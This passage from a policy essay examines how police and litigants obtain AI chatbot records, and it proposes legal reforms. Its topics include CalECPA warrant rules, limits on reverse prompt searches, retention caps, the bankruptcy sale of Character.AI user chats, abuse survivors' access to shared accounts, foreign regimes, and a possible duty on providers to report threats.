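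Demands for AI assistant records are growing quickly. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI disclosed content from 17 accounts, account data from 114, and data from one more in an emergency. A year later, the figures were 84, 307 and one, about three times as many in total. Press figures for late 2024 conflict because they count different things. Heise reported the total of 132 accounts, whereas TechSpot's comparison fits the accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content and 620 for account data, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times.

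OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It may have rejected the other nine or found no matching records. Police made 28 such requests in the next six months.

### Why a promise is not enough

A company can act before any court or legislature does. Pfefferkorn thinks that if a company announces early that it requires a warrant, police will know what to expect and its staff will handle requests consistently. A company can also stop collecting a record, as Google did with its central store of location history, without any law requiring it.

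A provider's policy can't override a valid court order, and the provider can change the policy at any time. If the provider breaks its own policy, a court won't necessarily exclude the resulting evidence. A statute can give users the right to have such evidence excluded, and it can bind all providers equally, including xAI and OpenAI.

Pfefferkorn argues that customers can push companies to do better, and cites the surge in Claude downloads after Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department over issues that included mass surveillance. But that dispute was in the news, and customers can't reward or punish a company for how it handles a subpoena they never hear about.

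### A warrant law that covers chats

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), in force since 2016, requires state and local police to get a warrant before they make a provider hand over electronic communications. Unlike the federal Act, it also requires a warrant for most information about how someone used a service. Police would need one to learn when a user opened ChatGPT, as well as what she asked. They could still get basic subscriber details, such as her name, through a less demanding legal process.

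CalECPA also requires police to notify the person they are investigating, though a judge can delay the notice. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the law. The law does not mention chatbots, but it probably covers them because its definition of a communication service includes services that store information about communications.

CalECPA allows companies to disclose records voluntarily unless another state or federal law forbids it, as ACLU of Northern California and ACLU's *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2025) explains. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that advised CalECPA's authors, filed the brief in the Pina case. If the California Supreme Court decides that the Stored Communications Act doesn't protect Adrian Pina's brother's messages, CalECPA won't stop a company from volunteering similar messages to police. CalECPA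 also doesn't bind federal agents.

Congress could fix much of this by adding prompts, replies, uploaded files and memories to the federal Act's definition of protected content, whether or not the provider also uses them for its own business. That would address both the California appeal court's reading and Judge Corley's doubt about ChatGPT. No American legislature appears to have passed a warrant rule specifically for chatbots in 2026.

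Prosecutors have a reasonable objection to copying all of CalECPA. Early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant, they may need sign-in times to find out which of three people in a house used an account. A law could keep the warrant rule for content and allow a court order on a lower standard for sign-in records, as federal law does now. This would protect users less than CalECPA does, but a few sign-in times reveal much less than a chat.

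Defendants have a stronger complaint, because a firmer federal ban would also block their subpoenas. In its brief, the ACLU concedes that the Act can interfere with defendants' constitutional rights. It calls for legislation, or for judges to make prosecutors obtain warrants on the defence's behalf, though it admits that such judicial efforts don't always work. A statute could instead let the defence apply directly to a judge for specific records. In the staircase case, the husband's lawyer could request his wife's chats about dizziness from the month before she died.

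### Limits on reverse searches

OpenAI's policy limits searches that begin with a prompt, because it requires a government request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn points out that a demand for everyone who typed a particular prompt would break that rule. But OpenAI used prompts to find an account for the agents in Maine, so it may be able to produce a longer list of accounts if a court orders it to.

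Legislators could ban such searches. New York's proposed Reverse Location and Reverse Keyword Search Prohibition Act, which supporters have introduced repeatedly since 2020, would do so for geofences and search terms. A similar ban for chatbots would need to cover prompts and replies, since a law about search engines might not apply to them.

A complete ban could have blocked the Maine warrant, which was very unlikely to expose an innocent person. A better law would allow a search only when police have a long, distinctive passage and good evidence that their suspect sent or received it. If the search found more than one account, the provider would give police nothing until a judge had reviewed the results. Police could not demand every user's questions about falls and pushes, even when investigating an unexplained death.

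CalECPA usefully adds that when California police have no identified target to notify, they must report the search to the state's Department of Justice, which publishes the information. The public would then learn how often police run such searches, without having to wait for a prosecution.

### Asking the user before the provider

In civil lawsuits, OpenAI already encourages people to seek an opponent's chats from the opponent first. Under a policy published in April 2026, it may object to a subpoena if the person demanding the data has not exhausted attempts to get it through discovery (OpenAI, 2026). A landlord in a lawsuit with his tenant, for example, would have to ask her first. She could then withhold privileged chats and argue that others are irrelevant, which OpenAI's lawyers couldn't do well because they don't know her case. Google also accepts civil demands, but promises to notify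 users before disclosing their data.

A court rule could require every provider to follow this order. The user may delete the records when she hears about the request, so a judge could order the provider to preserve a copy of the relevant conversations, without disclosing them, while the two sides argue. The preservation order should cover one account and a short period, so that it doesn't become another blanket ban on deletion.

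Anthropic encourages government agencies to request records directly from its customers where possible. This works less well in criminal investigations, where the customer may be the suspect. The approach makes much more sense when the customer is a bank and the suspect is one of its employees.

### Letting a judge read first

In *Tate*, Judge Dorfman privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations, then protected some and released others. A law could require the same kind of review for chats likely to contain medical, legal or family secrets. CalECPA already lets judges appoint a special master, an outside expert who checks that police receive only what the warrant covers.

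Private review by a judge can help defendants too. In *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a man accused of abusing his daughter was entitled to have the trial judge check confidential child-protection records for evidence that might help him, but not to have his lawyer search the whole file. A court could review a dead woman's chats, or a living witness's, in the same way.

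But a judge may not recognise what matters. The wife's question about new shoes might look irrelevant until the defence explains that the soles were slippery, so the lawyer should be able to tell the judge in private what to look for. Judges may also have too much to read. Jonathan Rinderknecht's 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT would take about 67 hours at 30 seconds each, so judges would need to narrow the dates first or pay someone else to read them.

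### Caps on how long providers keep chats

A retention cap would make providers delete records after a fixed time, whatever their own policies allow. For instance, a law could require them to erase a chat, along with any saved memories and file copies that came from it, within 30 days after the user deletes the chat.

US law already limits how long companies can keep young children's data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and undermined parents' deletion requests. The children's privacy rule behind that case allows companies to keep data only as long as reasonably necessary. European data protection law applies a similar principle to people of all ages, but neither sets a general limit in days for keeping chats.

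A retention cap should not apply to chats that users want to keep. Hannah may need her record of Craig's threat two years later, and a law that required its deletion would protect Craig. A limit for flagged chats is harder to set, because a provider may need them to spot someone who returns after a ban. The law could let providers keep those chats longer, but not indefinitely, and give users a right to challenge mistaken flags. It would also have to define when a court may suspend deletion, or another order like the one in the New York Times case could override the cap.

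### When the provider sells the chats

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It is now trying to sell its platform and users' conversations. Users could therefore lose control of their records without a warrant, a lawsuit or a stolen password.

Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to the sale of Character.AI users' records, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The records came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, Duncan (2026) reported for Oregon's justice department in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. They include conversations about self-harm with characters that posed as therapists,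 as well as internet addresses and the company's risk scores for flagged users. The company's privacy policy had promised, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

The states objected most strongly to the lack of limits on the buyer. A sale form filed on November 5 left out all nine conditions they had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On November 16, Character.AI signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company then three days old. The contract added promises about consent and minors, but these expire when the sale closes. It also requires the court to let the chats move without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

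The terms have since improved. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and accounts of under-18 users will not move to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says it is not selling to a data buyer and is moving the chats so that people can keep using them. That is a fair point, since some users would hate to lose years of conversations, but it doesn't explain why the buyer shouldn't have to keep the old privacy promises. The adult accounts could also include those of children who signed up with a false age.

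Under US bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal information would break the company's privacy policy, the court can approve it only after an independent ombudsman has reviewed it, and not if someone shows that the sale would violate other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) includes a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court has ordered such a review. The sale hearing is due on December 7 and 8, 2026.

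Amazon's *Changes to the Privacy Notice* provides that customer data sold with a business stays subject to earlier promises unless the customer agrees otherwise. A statute could make this simple rule compulsory, in bankruptcy and outside it, and give users time to delete their accounts before the sale. Creditors would probably get less money for the company, because the buyer could not use the data in ways customers had never agreed to.

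The law should also stop a buyer from reselling chats to data brokers or the government. Otherwise, police might be able to buy chats that they would need a warrant to demand.

### Removing an abuser's access

None of the rules described so far would remove Craig from Hannah's accounts. The closest federal model is the Safe Connections Act of 2022, which lets survivors of abuse separate their phone line from a plan they share with the abuser. The phone company normally has two business days to act and can't charge a fee. The survivor has to provide evidence of the abuse, such as a police report or a signed statement from a counsellor.

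The Act covers phone contracts, so it doesn't require OpenAI to remove anyone from a ChatGPT account. Federal rules under the Act do require phone companies to leave calls to listed abuse hotlines out of the call records that customers can see. Hannah can't delete those records herself, but if her hotline is on the list and the company follows the rules, Craig shouldn't find the number on the family bill.

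California went further with its 2025 law on connected devices, SB 50. A survivor can ask the company that manages a device's accounts to cut off an abuser's remote access, and the company generally has two days to do it. The law covers viewing data collected through the device as well as controlling the device, so it should apply to the man who opened Alexa recordings from a home he had to stay away from. It would also help with the doorbell camera that Amazon would not unlink without the abuser's password.

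SB 50 probably doesn't cover most chatbot accounts, because its protections are tied to a device and Hannah's ChatGPT history is tied to an account. A broader law could require AI providers to end other sessions at a survivor's request, separate linked household accounts and let the survivor choose when any notice is sent.

Requiring a police report or court order would exclude the many survivors who have neither, but if a claim alone were enough, an abuser could use the procedure to lock his partner out. A provider could instead act quickly on a counsellor's statement. The provider should save a copy of the history before changing anything, because either person may need it in court.

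### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union has made cross-border demands faster. Since August 18, 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in one member country order a provider in another to hand over content directly. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for content usually requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, though certain listed crimes also qualify. In some cases, the provider's country can object on limited grounds. Denmark does not take part.

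The Regulation may not cover every chatbot, because it applies to services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. ChatGPT's searchable history and file library support including it, while a service that erases each conversation when it ends would be harder to include. If ChatGPT qualifies, a French judge can skip the diplomatic route that OpenAI's policy describes for foreign requests to its Irish company. That policy took effect in January 2026, before the new rules did.

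European users have better protection against unnecessary storage. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it and gives people a qualified right to have it erased. It also restricts transfers in response to foreign court orders. But it allows exceptions for legal claims, and it generally doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. It would therefore do little for a woman whose husband reads her chats at home, and criminal law matters more in her situation.

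British police can ask a judge for an order to produce confidential records. Under an agreement with the United States, in force since October 2022, British authorities can also send orders directly to American providers when investigating serious crimes, as long as the orders don't target people in the US. OpenAI accepts requests made under such agreements. A British detective investigating a murder may therefore get chats without waiting months for help from the US Justice Department.

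In Canada, police generally need a judge's production order to get content, based on reasonable grounds to believe that a crime has occurred and that the records will provide evidence. Canadian law also protects internet addresses better than US law does. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses, which American police can often get with a subpoena. Canada began negotiating its own agreement with the United States in 2022.

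### Should providers have to report threats?

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter without alerting police, which created pressure for AI companies to share more with police. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible and would set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must report threats.

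Families of people killed in Tumbler Ridge have good reason to ask why a company could consider someone too dangerous to keep as a customer and tell no one outside the company. Darren Zhou's case shows that a report can help police protect someone. A legal duty to report would also make companies less free to stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

Several existing legal duties could serve as models. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about four times as many as in the second half of 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, although it is unclear how far this covers private chats with an AI. In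 many American states, therapists have a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten, following the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff* (1976).

Threats are harder to recognise than abuse images because they depend on context. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger. Suppose the company found a worrying conversation from one in every 100,000 of its 800 million weekly users and reported them all to police, and one in every 1,000 of those people would go on to attack someone. Both rates are invented. Police would get 8,000 reports a week, eight of them about future attackers. Officers might miss those eight, and a visit from armed police could harm a suicidal person.

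A broad reporting duty would also stop some users from confiding in chatbots. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may ask a chatbot for help because he isn't ready to tell a person. If he expects to be reported, he may not ask anyone. For the same reason, the duty would be hard to combine with Altman's proposed AI privilege.

A duty to report could create legal problems in the United States. If the government required providers to search every chat for threats, courts might treat the companies as its agents, and defendants could challenge the searches under the Fourth Amendment. The law on child sexual abuse material reduces this risk by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to search. But a similar duty for threats could tempt providers to search less, since they would have to report only the threats they knew about. The Stored Communications Act, if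 it covers chatbots, could also conflict with a Canadian duty to report, because its emergency exception might not cover the vaguer threats that Canada could want reported.

A workable duty to report threats to police would apply only after a trained person had read the conversation and found a specific, credible threat to someone's life. The company would send police the relevant messages with enough context to understand them, and keep the rest in case a judge ordered it to hand over more. It would publish how many reports it made and, where police could tell it, how many proved mistaken. A defendant should be able to get the whole conversation and the reviewer's notes.

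For victims such as Jane Doe, who says she reported her ex-boyfriend to OpenAI, a duty to respond to reports may matter more than a duty to scan chats. A law could require providers to have a person review each report within a day or two, preserve the relevant chats and pass any credible threat to police. Abusers would file false reports too, so the provider should not give any of the chats to the person who files a report. It could tell that person that it had contacted the police, so that they could ask the police what to do next.
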